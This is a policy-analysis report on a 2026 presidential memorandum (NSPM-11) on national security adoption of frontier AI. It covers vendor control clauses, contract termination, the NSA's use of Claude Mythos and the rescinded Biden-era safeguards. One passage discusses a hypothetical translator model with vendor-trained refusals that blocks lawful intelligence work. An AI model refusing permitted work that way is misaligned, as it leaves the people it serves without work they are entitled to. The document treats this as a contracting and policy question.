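| 3(a) | Defense secretary | Update Directive 3000.09, then review it every year | 3 September |
| 3(b) | Defense secretary, Director of National Intelligence, heads of other relevant agencies | End contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy | No date |
| 3(c) | Committee on National Security Systems, budget director | Issue a policy for AI in national security systems | 3 September |
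| 3(d) | Nobody named | Issue the classified annex | 3 September |
| 3(e) | Defense secretary, heads of intelligence and other national security agencies | Bring all other policies into line, then review them every year | After the new guidance |
| 4(a) | Defense secretary, Director of National Intelligence, heads of agencies with intelligence offices | Update purchasing procedures | 3 October |
| 4(b) | President's science adviser, budget director | Plan for more computing capacity | 3 September |
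| 4(c) | Defense and energy secretaries, Director of National Intelligence, NSA director | Form security partnerships with willing companies | 3 October |
| 4(d) | Energy secretary | Develop AI for national security through the Genesis Mission, a program for AI in science | No date |
| 4(e) | Director of National Intelligence; secretary of state | Study threats from foreign AI; devise a strategy for working with allies on them | No date |
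| 4(f) | Defense and energy secretaries, Director of National Intelligence, NSA director | Start exchanges for sharing data and models | 3 October |
| 5(a) | All agencies | Use special hiring and pay powers to recruit technical staff | No date |
| 5(b) | Personnel director | Begin setting up a reserve of outside experts | 3 October |
| 5(c) | Defense secretary, Director of National Intelligence | Introduce an AI training curriculum | 3 October |
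| 5(d) | All agencies | Research ways to make AI reliable, robust, steerable and controllable | No date |
| 5(e) | Defense secretary, Director of National Intelligence, NSA director | Write a joint strategy on AI risk, with baseline security practices | 3 October |
| 5(f) | Defense secretary through the NSA, Director of National Intelligence | Submit standard testing methods | 3 October |

Section 3(f), which rescinds NSM-25, needed no further agency action. Eleven of the other tasks have deadlines. The defense secretary shares responsibility for seven of them and the Director of National Intelligence for six, so a delay in either office would hold up much of the program.

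The wording also affects what counts as meeting a deadline. The defense secretary had to "issue" the new weapons directive, but the personnel director only had to "initiate efforts to establish" the expert reserve. Officials had to submit the testing methods and the security strategy for White House review before publishing them, and Trump set no deadline for that review.

The schedule therefore favors speed. Agencies had to have faster purchasing procedures by 3 October, but by then the common testing methods might only have been submitted to the White House. The memorandum still requires testing, but agencies can buy models before the common methods are ready, and each can apply its own standard until then.

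### The two documents compared

| | Executive Order 14409 | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | The Treasury, Homeland Security, the Pentagon, the Justice Department and White House offices | The Pentagon, intelligence agencies, other national security agencies and White House offices |
| What is mandatory | Agencies must strengthen cyber defenses, set up the clearinghouse and design the model review | Agencies must adopt frontier models, keep vendors from disabling them, and end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy |
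| Who tests models | The NSA director judges cyber ability against classified benchmarks before release | National security agencies test the systems they adopt; the Pentagon, through the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence supply common methods |
| What companies are asked for | Early access to covered models and help in choosing trusted partners, both voluntary | Contract terms that leave control of deployed systems with the government; security partnerships, which are voluntary |
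| What companies get | Protection for trade secrets, test results where appropriate, and coordinated repairs for software flaws | Contracts, plus threat intelligence, joint attack exercises, help with vetting staff and technical support |
| Deadlines | 2 July and 1 August | 3 September and 3 October |

Sources differ on how closely the memorandum and the executive order are connected. The Congressional Research Service calls NSPM-11 "a related document" and considers its security partnerships a way to support the order's objectives. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* treats the memorandum as one of several AI measures that week. The White House fact sheet on the memorandum lists the order among Trump's earlier AI measures, along with the Pentagon's May agreements, but does not present the order and the memorandum as parts of one plan.

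The best evidence that the order and the memorandum were designed together is the overlap in personnel. The NSA's director decides which models the order covers, and under the memorandum the NSA's AI Security Center helps companies protect their most advanced models. The Committee on National Security Systems had to improve the cyber defense of national security systems by 2 July and issue a policy for AI in them by 3 September. Whether or not anyone planned it, the same officials will therefore deal with the same companies about many of the same models.

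The texts themselves suggest otherwise. Neither document cites the other, and the memorandum never uses the term "covered frontier model". The drafters also left out an obvious connection. Trump wants national security staff to have models as good as the public's, and under the order the government may receive a model weeks before the public does. But neither text lets a military unit or intelligence analyst start using a model during those weeks.

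The timing is also weak evidence of a single design. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, noted that the signed order is nearly identical to a draft that leaked on 22 May. If Trump had signed it in May as expected, the two documents would not have appeared in the same week. They also had different immediate causes, although both involved Anthropic. The order followed the announcement of Mythos, and the memorandum followed the contract dispute. This evidence fits two policies that share officials and a general aim better than it fits a single design.

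If a company that sells models to the Pentagon refused to submit a new one for early review, the refusal alone would be a poor legal basis for ending its contracts. The memorandum requires agencies to end contracts over a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its section 2, which does not mention review before release. An official might treat the refusal as such a pattern if the executive order and the memorandum formed one scheme.

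## The bar on vendors disabling or changing deployed models

Section 2(c) of NSPM-11 contains the vendor clause, a single sentence that addresses the fear that a company might withdraw or alter a model during an operation. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary has the "capability" to "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" any AI system on which American personnel rely for their missions. The phrase "without Federal Government knowledge and approval" applies to material modification and perhaps to the other acts as well.

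The clause binds companies only through their contracts. Commentators, including Nguyen, often describe it as a ban on kill switches, which are means of stopping a machine or program from a distance, whatever its user wants. The memorandum does not use the term. It fits the word "disable" well, but the clause's other verbs cover less obvious interference, such as slowing a model down or replacing it with a different version.

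### The wording of section 2(c)

The word "capability" makes the clause stricter than a ban on misconduct. A vendor that has never interfered with a model, and promises not to, still fails the test if its engineers could log in and stop the model. However, agencies may meet the test through contract clauses, which can forbid the vendor to use its access or require the vendor to give it up, but don't by themselves remove the technical ability.

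Agencies could therefore read the clause strictly or leniently. On the strict reading, a vendor must have no technical means of disabling or changing the model, which usually means the government runs the model itself. On the lenient reading, a vendor lacks the capability if it has no legal right to interfere. The reference to contractual clauses favors the lenient reading, and an agency that wants to use a vendor's own servers has little choice but to adopt it. But a contractual promise does not protect against a vendor that is willing to break it or a hacker who has broken into the vendor's systems.

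"Commercial entity" covers the company that trained the model, the cloud company that runs the machines, and the contractor that builds the model into a larger system. It does not cover the government, so an agency that loses a model because another part of the government restricts it has no complaint under section 2(c). Parts of the NSA lost a model this way within three weeks of the signing.

The definitions in section 6 do not cover any of the four forbidden acts. Preventing use presumably means locking people out, for example by closing their accounts, while disabling means stopping the model itself. A degraded model still runs, but more slowly or with more mistakes. "Materially modify" is the hardest term to apply. It surely covers a new version with different weights but not a repair to the login page. Changes to the filters around a model, or to the standing instructions that a vendor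 adds to every request, are less clear because they leave the weights alone but can change what the model will do.

The White House fact sheet words the rule differently. It describes a system that nobody can "disable, degrade, or modify" without "prior approval", so approval covers all three acts. It leaves out the ban on preventing use and the word "materially", and without that word even small changes would need approval. In the memorandum, the words about knowledge and approval come directly after "materially modify". If they apply only to that phrase, an agency may approve a change to a model, but it may not let a vendor keep the power to block, disable or degrade one. Nguyen's summary is closer to the fact sheet, since he applies approval to disabling and degrading as well.

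The difference matters when an agency wants a vendor to be able to shut down a model remotely, for example because a copy might fall into enemy hands. The agency could agree to this in advance under the fact sheet's version, but not under the closer reading of the memorandum. The word "knowledge" also matters. A general permission for automatic updates is a form of prior approval, but officials who gave it in January may not know what changed in March. Where the two versions differ, the memorandum prevails because the fact sheet contains no orders.

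The clause applies only to systems that personnel "depend on for their missions", and the memorandum does not define when dependence begins. A two-week trial probably falls outside the clause. A tool that analysts started using for convenience may gradually become covered as they stop doing the work any other way. A careful contract would list the systems the clause covers, to prevent disputes during a crisis.

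### One translator in four deployments

Suppose an intelligence unit uses a model to translate intercepted radio messages. The vendor reads an alarming press report about how the unit uses the translations, and wants to stop the model or make it refuse the work. Whether the vendor can do so depends on where the model runs.

If the unit uses the vendor's own service, the vendor can do everything the clause forbids. It can close the account, substitute another version or tighten a filter so that certain messages come back untranslated. A contract would have to remove the vendor's right to suspend service, lock the version in use, and require government approval for new versions and filter changes. It would also have to require the vendor to continue the service for some months after any break between the parties. These terms are only promises, so to satisfy the strict reading, the agency would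 need a spare copy of the weights, which a third party would hold and release if the vendor cut the unit off, and hardware to run it on. OpenAI's February agreement with the Pentagon raises this problem, because the company serves its models only from the cloud and updates its own safety software.

When a vendor manages a copy of its model in a classified cloud, the weights are on machines cut off from the public internet, and the vendor's security-cleared employees maintain them. The vendor's head office cannot reach the translator, but these employees can if they have administrator rights. The contract would have to require that each change be approved by an official and recorded, and that the employees give up their access on demand. The cloud company would need to accept similar terms, since it can turn off the machines. The vendor could still withdraw its employees, and the translator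 would then keep working until something broke that only they knew how to repair.

If the government holds the weights and runs them on its own hardware, the vendor cannot stop or alter the translator. The agency could still lose the legal right to use the model if the license expires or the vendor cancels it, so the contract would have to let the agency keep using its copy during a dispute and for a fixed time afterward. The contract should also rule out any hidden dependence on the vendor, such as software that stops working unless it can confirm a valid license. Claude Gov resembled this arrangement in that Anthropic had no access to the model after delivery. But the model ran on partners' platforms, so those partners may have been able to stop or alter it even though Anthropic could not.

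The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, so it may not know that the unit exists, and it cannot remotely disable or change copies that others have already made. The agency may have no contract with the developer, only a public license, which the agency's lawyers should check for conditions that could end the permission. If a contractor installs and maintains the model, the contractor needs the same terms as any other company with access. The clause's reference to adversaries matters more for open-weight models, because a hostile intelligence service can download the same weights and look for inputs that make the translator fail.

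The last two arrangements come closest to what Trump ordered, but they require hardware the agencies lacked. In late May, The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA* relayed a New York Times report that intelligence agencies had too few of Nvidia's latest Grace Blackwell chips to run current models from OpenAI and others. The White House had approved $9 billion for new chips, but Congress still had to agree. Until the chips arrive, an agency that insists on running its own models may have to use older ones, even though it is supposed to use the newest under the adoption pillar.

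### Patches, retirements and trained-in refusals

In the simplest case, the clause could do harm by delaying an urgent security patch. Suppose a researcher discovers that a certain string of characters in a radio message makes the translator skip everything after it. If the vendor hosts the model, it could add a filter within hours. But the filter might be a material change, which would need approval, and Trump did not say which official gives it. "Federal Government" could mean the unit's commander, the contracting officer or somebody at the NSA. If the vendor can't reach anyone to approve the filter over a weekend, the unit must either keep using a translator that an enemy can cause to skip text or go without it until Monday.

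A contract can largely solve this by approving a narrow class of emergency repairs in advance, provided that the vendor notifies a named office at once and can reverse the change. Such a term fits the fact sheet easily, and it fits the memorandum if officials receive the notice before the change takes effect. Under NSPM-12, the companion order on cybersecurity, the NSA's director may also issue emergency directives to protect national security systems, acting as the government's "National Manager" for them. But this power requires intelligence of an adversary's "capability and intent" to target those systems, according to SecurityWeek, so a flaw that an academic recently found might not qualify.

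Officials also need to know about a flaw before they can approve a repair. Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand have proposed that companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more report material vulnerabilities within seven days, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). With or without the clause, a model like Claude Gov can't be repaired quickly, because the vendor can only replace it.

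Retirement is a slower process, in which vendors withdraw old versions to free computing hardware for new ones. If the translator runs on the vendor's service, withdrawing it stops the agency from using it, and on the closer reading of the memorandum the vendor may not even have the power to do this. Taken literally, that would oblige a company to run a three-year-old model indefinitely for one customer, and a sensible vendor would charge for it. A workable contract would set a minimum period of support and a long notice period, and perhaps require the vendor to hand over the weights at the end. If the agency already has the weights, retirement means only that improvements stop. The translator will slowly fall behind as the people whose speech it translates adopt new slang and code words, but that would hardly count as the vendor degrading it.

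The hardest case is a refusal that the vendor trained in before delivery. Suppose the translator already refuses to process conversations that appear to involve Americans when it arrives. Nobody disabled or altered it after the unit came to depend on it, so the most natural reading is that the vendor clause does not apply. An official could argue that the vendor still prevented use of the system for part of its mission, even though it did so before delivery. That argument reads the clause very broadly, because every model does some tasks badly or refuses them, and all of these limits come from choices made in training.

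The requirement that AI be steerable gives the official a better argument. If the unit cannot get the translator to work on messages it may lawfully read, the model is not steerable toward the unit's objectives, and the agency should not have accepted it. This makes testing before delivery the main defense. Testers will easily find a refusal that appears every time, but they may miss one that appears only in rare circumstances, which is why government lawyers in the Anthropic litigation stressed what a vendor could do to a model before handing it over. A ban on later interference does not address that risk. A contract could require the vendor to disclose any refusals it deliberately trained into the model, and either supply a version without them or accept that the agency will buy elsewhere.

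### Ending contracts under section 3(b)

As a penalty, section 3(b) orders agency heads to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policies in section 2. The defense secretary acts for the Pentagon's systems, the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies' systems, and other agency heads for other national security systems. A company could therefore lose its Army contracts but keep one to answer farmers' questions for the Department of Agriculture.

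Termination for default costs a company much more than termination for convenience. Suppose a company has done $30 million of work on a $100 million contract. If the agency ends the contract for convenience, the usual federal terms entitle the company to payment for that work, with a reasonable profit on it, and to the costs of winding up. The company loses the profit it expected on the other $70 million. If the agency ends the contract for default, it pays only for the work it has accepted. It can also buy the remaining work elsewhere and charge the company for any extra cost. If the replacement costs $90 million, the company could owe $20 million. A default also stays on the company's record when it bids for other federal work.

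Termination for default, however, requires a failure to perform. A company that delivers what it promised has not defaulted, even if it publicly criticizes the Pentagon. If a court later finds that a default termination was unjustified, it usually treats it as a termination for convenience. Officials who want to act on a "pattern of conduct" will therefore mostly terminate for convenience, where the government has very wide discretion and a company has to show something like bad faith to win. This may differ for the prototype agreements that the Pentagon often uses with AI companies, which fall outside the ordinary purchasing rules and let the parties negotiate the termination terms.

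The test is vague. "Repeatedly" and "pattern" both suggest that one refusal is not enough, but Trump set no number or time period. He also did not limit the test to a company's conduct under its government contracts. The policies in section 2 are mostly instructions to agencies, and it is hard to see how a company could act inconsistently with an instruction to remove barriers to adoption. Only a few, chiefly the vendor clause and the ban on ideological bias, translate easily into rules for vendors. The memorandum has no procedure for warning a company or hearing its side, so the company has only the protections in its contract and the general law.

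Several summaries make the test sound more definite than it is. Crowell & Moring describe it as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, and Breaking Defense reported it in similar terms. Usage limits do not appear in section 3(b), though officials may well apply the test to such companies. A company that proposes a limit in negotiations but signs without it has not done anything that clearly meets the test.

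The order also covers contracts on which such a company is a subcontractor. The government has no direct contract with a subcontractor, so it would be terminating its contract with the main contractor, which may have done nothing wrong. Suppose a defense company runs a $400 million logistics system in which a disfavored vendor's model writes the weekly summaries. Ending the whole contract over the summaries would be absurd, and in practice the agency would tell the main contractor to replace the model. Tillipman told Breaking Defense that the administration clearly wants to make it easier to remove contractors, including subcontractors, and added, "I'm waiting to see what that looks like in a clause."

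Termination can take away a model that people depend on, which works against the policy's aim of keeping tools available. Section 3(b) therefore allows waivers of up to one year for relationships necessary for national security. Possible grounds include operational imperatives, testing, sharing threat intelligence and other mission-critical uses, with closer oversight and measures to reduce the risk. The agency head must send a written report to the president's science adviser and national security adviser within 30 days, and cannot delegate it. Trump did not require anyone to tell Congress or the public, and he did not say whether an agency can renew a waiver when it expires.

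### The NSA and Claude Mythos

The NSA's reported use of Claude Mythos is the closest case to what the waivers are for. In April, a month after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos Preview anyway. The agency was reportedly among the first 40 organizations to get the model through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access program for security researchers. According to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, the NSA first used Mythos on its own systems, then looked for weaknesses in Microsoft's, and later began exploring offensive operations. By early June, about six Anthropic engineers were working on site, according to Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times* (2026), a summary of that newspaper's reporting. Whether the NSA has used the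 model in attacks is unconfirmed.

The exception was made because Mythos runs on older chips, which supposedly made it the only short-term option for the NSA's classified networks, according to The Decoder's account of the New York Times report. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, personally approved the arrangement. The contract that the two sides were completing in late May reportedly bars the model from processing Americans' data and omits the phrase "any lawful use". The White House wanted to use the contract as a template for agreements with other companies.

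If that report is right, the White House accepted a usage limit from Anthropic that was close to one of the two the Pentagon had rejected in February, and did so days before Trump signed an order that many readers took to forbid such limits. The most likely explanation is that officials wanted the model badly enough to compromise. The contract is also evidence against the broadest reading of section 3(b), because an administration that treated every usage limit as a ground for termination would be unlikely to choose this contract as a template.

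Breaking Defense linked the arrangement to the memorandum's waivers, but no public report shows that anyone has granted a formal one. The NSA deal was under way before waivers existed. A waiver would be necessary only if an official had first found that Anthropic's conduct met the test in section 3(b), and no such finding is public. For Pentagon systems, Hegseth would have to make the finding, grant the waiver and sign the report. A waiver would not cancel the supply chain risk designation, which rests on separate laws.

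The NSA then lost part of its access anyway. According to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), some NSA analysts learned on 19 June that they could no longer use Mythos 5, a newer version, because of export controls the administration had imposed on Anthropic that month. One of the article's two anonymous sources said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under prior arrangements. A US official told The Economist's defense editor that the NSA's red teams, which attack its own networks to find weaknesses, had lost the model because their authority to use it came through Glasswing.

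So the government's own decision caused a national security agency to lose a model it was using, two weeks after Trump ordered that no company should be able to cause such a loss. The vendor clause did not cover that decision. It is unclear whether Anthropic cut off the analysts or their managers told them to stop. If Anthropic cut them off, it had the kind of capability that section 2(c) is meant to remove. Moon (2026) reported in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* that by 27 June the government had let Anthropic restore Mythos to selected organizations. On 1 July Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) wrote in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* that Mythos 5 was expected to return for its users. Neither report settles whether the NSA's analysts were included.

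### Contract language since June

Much of the clause's effect depends on wording agencies must negotiate. Nand Mulchandani, a former CIA chief technology officer, told Breaking Defense that the memorandum guides the officials who negotiate, "but it depends on the contract you write." Tillipman also thought the administration would have to carry out the policy company by company.

On 20 October the Pentagon issued standard contract language for AI that covers ideological bias, which the memorandum also bans, but not control of deployed models. John Tenaglia, who heads the Pentagon's contracting policy, sent acquisition leaders three templates for carrying out Trump's July 2025 order against ideologically biased models, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. They have different uses: one helps an office choose what a vendor must disclose, one lists the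 documents bidders must submit, and one supplies contract terms. For civilian purchases, the General Services Administration, the government's central buying agency, took comments until 3 August on a revised draft rule for language models. *GSA’s draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms* (Robles, 2026) reports that contractors thought the draft had improved but wanted more changes.

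The October templates suggest how a vendor clause might reach contracts. Compliance with the policy is mandatory, but each part of the Pentagon may adapt the wording to the purchase and its risks. In the guidance, Tenaglia also acknowledges that a reseller knows less about a model than its developer does. A vendor clause written in the same way could be much stricter in some commands' contracts than in others, and a reseller might promise things that only the developer can deliver. The templates came nearly 15 months after Trump's order on bias. At that rate, standard language for section 2(c) would appear around September 2027, though individual contracts could include such terms much sooner.

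### For and against the clause

The first argument for the clause is that users come to depend on deployed models. A unit that adopts the translator will, over a year or two, reassign its linguists and forget its old procedures. If the model then stops, the unit cannot easily go back to working without it, and people in the field may die because a warning went untranslated. Nguyen describes a government that relies on technology it did not design and cannot easily give up. On this view, the government needs control of deployed systems if it is to use commercial AI in war, whatever one thinks of Anthropic.

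Even a military that trusts its vendors has a security reason to remove any remote shut-off they hold, because a hacker who broke into the company could use it. This seems to me the best reason for the clause, and it supports the strict reading, because a contractual promise would not stop a hacker.

Critics reasonably worry about slower safety fixes for vendor-hosted models, which a company can otherwise repair in hours. But unannounced changes are dangerous too. A filter that blocks one attack may also block a legitimate phrase, and soldiers should not discover this during an operation. Approving emergency repairs in advance would remove most of the delay, but only if agencies write that approval into their contracts and have somebody on duty to receive the notices.

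The objection about misuse is more serious. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* points out that a company could not withdraw a deployed model on its own, even if it had safety concerns about how the military was using it. Defenders answer that courts, Congress and inspectors general exist to deal with unlawful conduct, and that vendors are not elected. They can add that vendors are often bad at detecting misuse. Anthropic could not see what users asked Claude Gov, so it would have learned of abuse from the press.

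That reply is strong for models that the government runs itself, where the clause removes a check that hardly existed. It is weaker for services that a vendor hosts and monitors. The vendor might be the first outsider to notice that an agency was using a model to track protesters, and courts and the public learn of such uses late when the work is classified. The vendor could still refuse to renew the contract or supply the next version, but the current use would continue. Nguyen would have Congress set the limits by law, which would at least take the decision away from both the vendor and the officials it is dealing with.

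The last objection is that companies will stay away from government work. Horowitz asks how the United States benefits from depriving itself of a leading AI company's talent and technology. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September appeals ruling against Anthropic widened the conduct that can make a supplier a security risk and left contractors less certain of where they stand. Section 3(b) adds to that uncertainty because a company cannot easily tell what would count as a pattern.

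So far there is little sign of a shortage of bidders. Eight companies signed up for the classified networks in May, after seeing what happened to Anthropic. But that was before Trump signed the memorandum, and most of them are large enough to absorb a canceled contract. A small company with one government customer would have more to fear from a termination for default. The companies most likely to be put off may also be those with the most popular commercial products, because they need the Pentagon least. If one of them declined to bid, the military would have firmer control over the models it uses but a worse selection to choose from.

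## The Biden-era rules the memorandum rescinded, and what replaced them

Until June 2026, Biden's NSM-25 and a framework that the White House published with it limited how agencies could use AI models. In section 3(f) of NSPM-11, Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance". That phrase almost certainly covers the framework, which Biden's officials wrote to carry out NSM-25. Trump ordered a new governance policy within 90 days but did not keep the old rules in force until then.

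### NSM-25 and the 2024 framework

Biden signed NSM-25 on 24 October 2024. Like NSPM-11, it was largely meant to get agencies to use more AI. In the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), he told agencies to plan computing facilities for large models, buy AI faster and hire more technical staff. He also wanted them to protect human rights, civil liberties, privacy and safety, and left the details to the framework. Every agency that used AI in a national security system needed a chief AI officer and a board of senior officials to oversee that use.

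The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) prohibited nine uses of AI, including tracking people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech. Agencies also could not use AI to unlawfully suppress speech or the right to a lawyer, or to unlawfully disadvantage people because of traits such as race, sex or religion. They could not use it to infer a person's religion, ethnicity or politics from biometric data alone, or to infer emotions without a lawful and justified reason. Nor could they let AI make the final decision on someone's immigration status.

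The other three prohibitions concerned military and intelligence decisions, and two of them allowed AI under certain conditions. AI could estimate civilian casualties before a strike, but only after rigorous testing and with trained staff supervising. Agencies could circulate intelligence reports based solely on AI if the reports told readers so. The third prohibition had no exceptions and required a human to stay "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

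Besides the prohibited uses, the Biden-era rules restricted "high-impact" uses, where AI output was a principal basis for a decision that could seriously endanger national security, rights or safety. Examples included identifying people in real time by their biometrics for military or police action, labeling someone a suspected terrorist, and running malicious software that spreads without human oversight. Agencies could proceed with these uses only if they put a detailed set of guardrails in place (Breaking Defense, 2024). Directive 3000.09 continued to govern autonomous weapons.

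Under the Biden-era rules, an intelligence agency that wanted to use a model to score travelers as possible terrorists, for example, first had to document the purpose, expected benefit and risks, and show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives. It had to check the quality of the data, test the model in realistic conditions and, where practicable, have someone outside the development team evaluate it. If the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use the model. The agency also had to train operators in how the model fails and how to avoid trusting it too much, and establish who was accountable for decisions based on it. After launch, the agency had to keep monitoring and testing the model.

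An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of these practices for up to a year at a time, for example if one would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer had to inform the department head and the national security adviser within three days, and departments had to publish the number of waivers every year. The waivers in NSPM-11 instead let an agency keep a vendor that it would otherwise have to drop.

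Agencies also had to send the White House an annual inventory of their high-impact uses and give staff a protected way to report misuse. Privacy and civil liberties officials had to report on their oversight at least once a year, publicly as far as secrecy allowed. Seven departments and offices had to report their progress to the president every year for at least five years. Nobody could sue to enforce these requirements, because both Biden documents contain the same disclaimer as NSPM-11.

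Biden relied on the AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency in the Commerce Department, to test models that companies planned to release to the public. Developers could volunteer their models for tests before and after release. Within 180 days, the institute was to try to test at least two frontier models for their ability to cause harm on their own or to help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. The NSA and the Energy Department were to run classified tests for cyber and nuclear risks.

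### Changes before June 2026

Trump began undoing these rules more than a year before NSPM-11. In January 2025 he rescinded Executive Order 14110, Biden's broad order on AI, which had called for NSM-25. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, the White House budget office then issued two new memoranda on using and buying AI. One of them, M-25-21, replaced the Biden memorandum M-24-10 for ordinary federal systems. The national security framework had taken part of its list of high-impact uses from M-24-10, so that part now referred to a withdrawn document.

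NSM-25 itself remained in force. Agencies had 180 days to start following the framework's main requirements, the minimum practices for high-impact AI. That put the deadline in late April 2025, three months after Biden left office, so an administration that disliked the requirements had to enforce them.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In August the Pentagon moved its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which oversees the responsible use of AI across the department, lower in its hierarchy. The office's head had reported directly to the deputy secretary but now reported to the under secretary for research and engineering, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published on 14 October 2026. Emil Michael, who holds that post, later led the negotiations with Anthropic.

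Hegseth's January 2026 strategy changed what the Pentagon means by "Responsible AI". The term had referred to the ethical principles the department adopted in 2020 and the methods for applying them. According to GAO, the strategy "clarified" that Responsible AI means using models without vendors' limits on lawful military use. The definition now includes the position Michael took in the dispute with Anthropic.

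### The rules compared

In the table, "dropped" means that NSPM-11 has no equivalent rule. Some of what the dropped rules prohibited is still illegal under other law. For example, the Constitution forbids most racial discrimination by the government, whatever technology an official uses.

| Biden-era rule | NSPM-11 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No tracking of people solely for exercising their rights | No "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance | Dropped in favor of a general legal test |
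| No unlawful suppression of speech or of the right to a lawyer | No use of AI "to censor free speech" | Speech kept in other words; right to a lawyer dropped |
| No unlawful disadvantage because of race, sex, religion and similar traits | No "ideological bias" | Dropped; the new ban concerns something else |
| No inferring of emotions, or of religion, ethnicity or politics from biometrics alone | Nothing | Dropped |
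| No final immigration decisions by AI | Nothing | Dropped |
| Testing and trained staff for casualty estimates | Testing of all AI systems | Specific rule dropped; testing kept |
| Warnings on intelligence reports based solely on AI | Nothing | Dropped |
| A human in the loop for nuclear decisions | Nothing in the public text | Dropped, unless the classified annex restores it |
| Risk assessment, training and monitoring for high-impact uses | A governance policy for national security systems | Left to the policy |
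| Human responsibility for decisions made with AI | Commanders and agency heads accountable; systems controllable | Kept in other words |
| Inventories, oversight reports and public totals of waivers | "Reporting requirements" in the governance policy | Left to the policy |
| Protected channels for whistleblowers | Nothing | Dropped |
| Review of rules on commercially bought data; Justice Department guidance on constitutional questions | Nothing | Dropped |
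| Voluntary testing of new models through the civilian standards agency | Nothing | Dropped here; similar testing continues under other measures |
| A strategy to promote international norms for AI | A strategy for working with allies on threats from foreign AI | Replaced by a narrower task |
| Yearly review of each department's AI guidance | Yearly review of each agency's AI guidance | Kept |
| Autonomous weapons left to Directive 3000.09 | An order to update the directive | Left to the new directive |

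Only one of the nine uses Biden prohibited, suppressing speech, has a close counterpart in NSPM-11. Trump's version may be stricter, because Biden banned only unlawful suppression. An agency that used a model to find legal but unwelcome posts, and then pressed a website to remove them, could break Trump's rule even if no court had found its conduct illegal.

The ban on ideological bias is harder to interpret because the memorandum does not define the term. The White House fact sheet says NSM-25 burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" but does not name any. The phrase most likely refers to the framework's requirement to check whether a model performs worse for some demographic groups. This check has a military use, since a face recognition system that confuses men of one ethnic group with each other could send soldiers to the wrong house. NSPM-11's demands for reliable and robust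 systems could still justify the check, but they do not require it.

Little in NSM-25's text supports the fact sheet's other complaint, that the Biden memorandum fostered dependence on a single vendor. Biden ordered a working group to recommend purchasing changes that would make it easier for inexperienced companies to compete and give the government "access to a wide range of AI systems". If the Pentagon ended up with only Claude on its classified networks, that was contrary to this part of NSM-25.

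Model testing also changed less than Nguyen suggests in writing that Biden routed the testing of frontier models through the civilian standards agency and that Trump is bringing it in-house. NSM-25 let the agencies that wanted to use a system judge whether it was fit for national security use, and expressly excluded the AI Safety Institute from that judgment. The institute tested for the danger that a model might pose once the public had it. The Commerce Department's agreements of May 2026 and the review under Executive Order 14409 now serve that purpose, with a larger role for the NSA.

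### The governance policy and the classified annex

The policy for AI in national security systems will mainly determine how many of the old safeguards return. The Committee on National Security Systems and the budget director are due to issue it by 3 September 2026. Trump named M-25-21 as an example of the civilian rules the policy should resemble where appropriate. M-25-21 has its own category of high-impact AI. Before using such a system, a civilian agency must test it and assess its likely effects. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators, ensure humans can intervene and give affected people a way to appeal.

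A policy that followed M-25-21 closely would therefore restore most of the minimum practices in Biden's framework. It would not restore the prohibited uses, because M-25-21 has no list of them. The words "to the extent appropriate" also let the drafters leave out anything they consider unsuited to military or intelligence work. Some omissions would be justified, such as not giving a right of appeal to a foreign officer whose messages the NSA translates.

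The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, which run many of these systems, have representatives on the committee, so they will help write the rules for their own AI. Trump required the drafters to coordinate with his science adviser and consult the heads of intelligence agencies. He did not require them to consult privacy officials or publish the result. Biden had wanted his framework made public as far as feasible, which is why outsiders can compare it with NSPM-11.

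It is unconfirmed whether the committee and the budget office met the September deadline, or whether officials issued the classified annex due the same day. They could issue the annex without announcing it. NSM-25 also had a classified annex. The new annex might contain further limits, such as a rule on nuclear decisions, or exceptions to the public text, but it cannot authorize what a statute forbids.

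The rescission and the bans on censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance took effect immediately, on 5 June. Even if the new policy appeared on time, national security agencies spent three months without a presidential rule requiring risk assessments or monitoring for high-impact AI. M-25-21 does not apply to national security systems, so it did not fill the gap.

Agencies' own rules may have filled part of the gap. In section 3(e), Trump told agency heads to bring their policies into line once the new guidance came out, which implies that existing policies continue until then. But he also rescinded guidance "associated" with NSM-25, and an agency lawyer could read that to include rules the agency wrote to comply with it. One unresolved detail is an undated web page from the Pentagon's CDAO that refers AI teams to the 2024 framework as a resource. Agency heads must review their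 guidance every year after the first update, so no annual review was due by December 2026.

### What counts as unlawful surveillance

Suppose an analyst buys location records for a million phones and asks a model to list everyone who attended a protest and also visits a particular mosque. Under the Biden framework, the main question would have been whether the agency was tracking these people solely because they exercised their rights of assembly and religion. Under NSPM-11, the question is whether the search is "unauthorized or unlawful". If the analyst's superiors approved it, the answer depends on the law about purchased data, which is unsettled.

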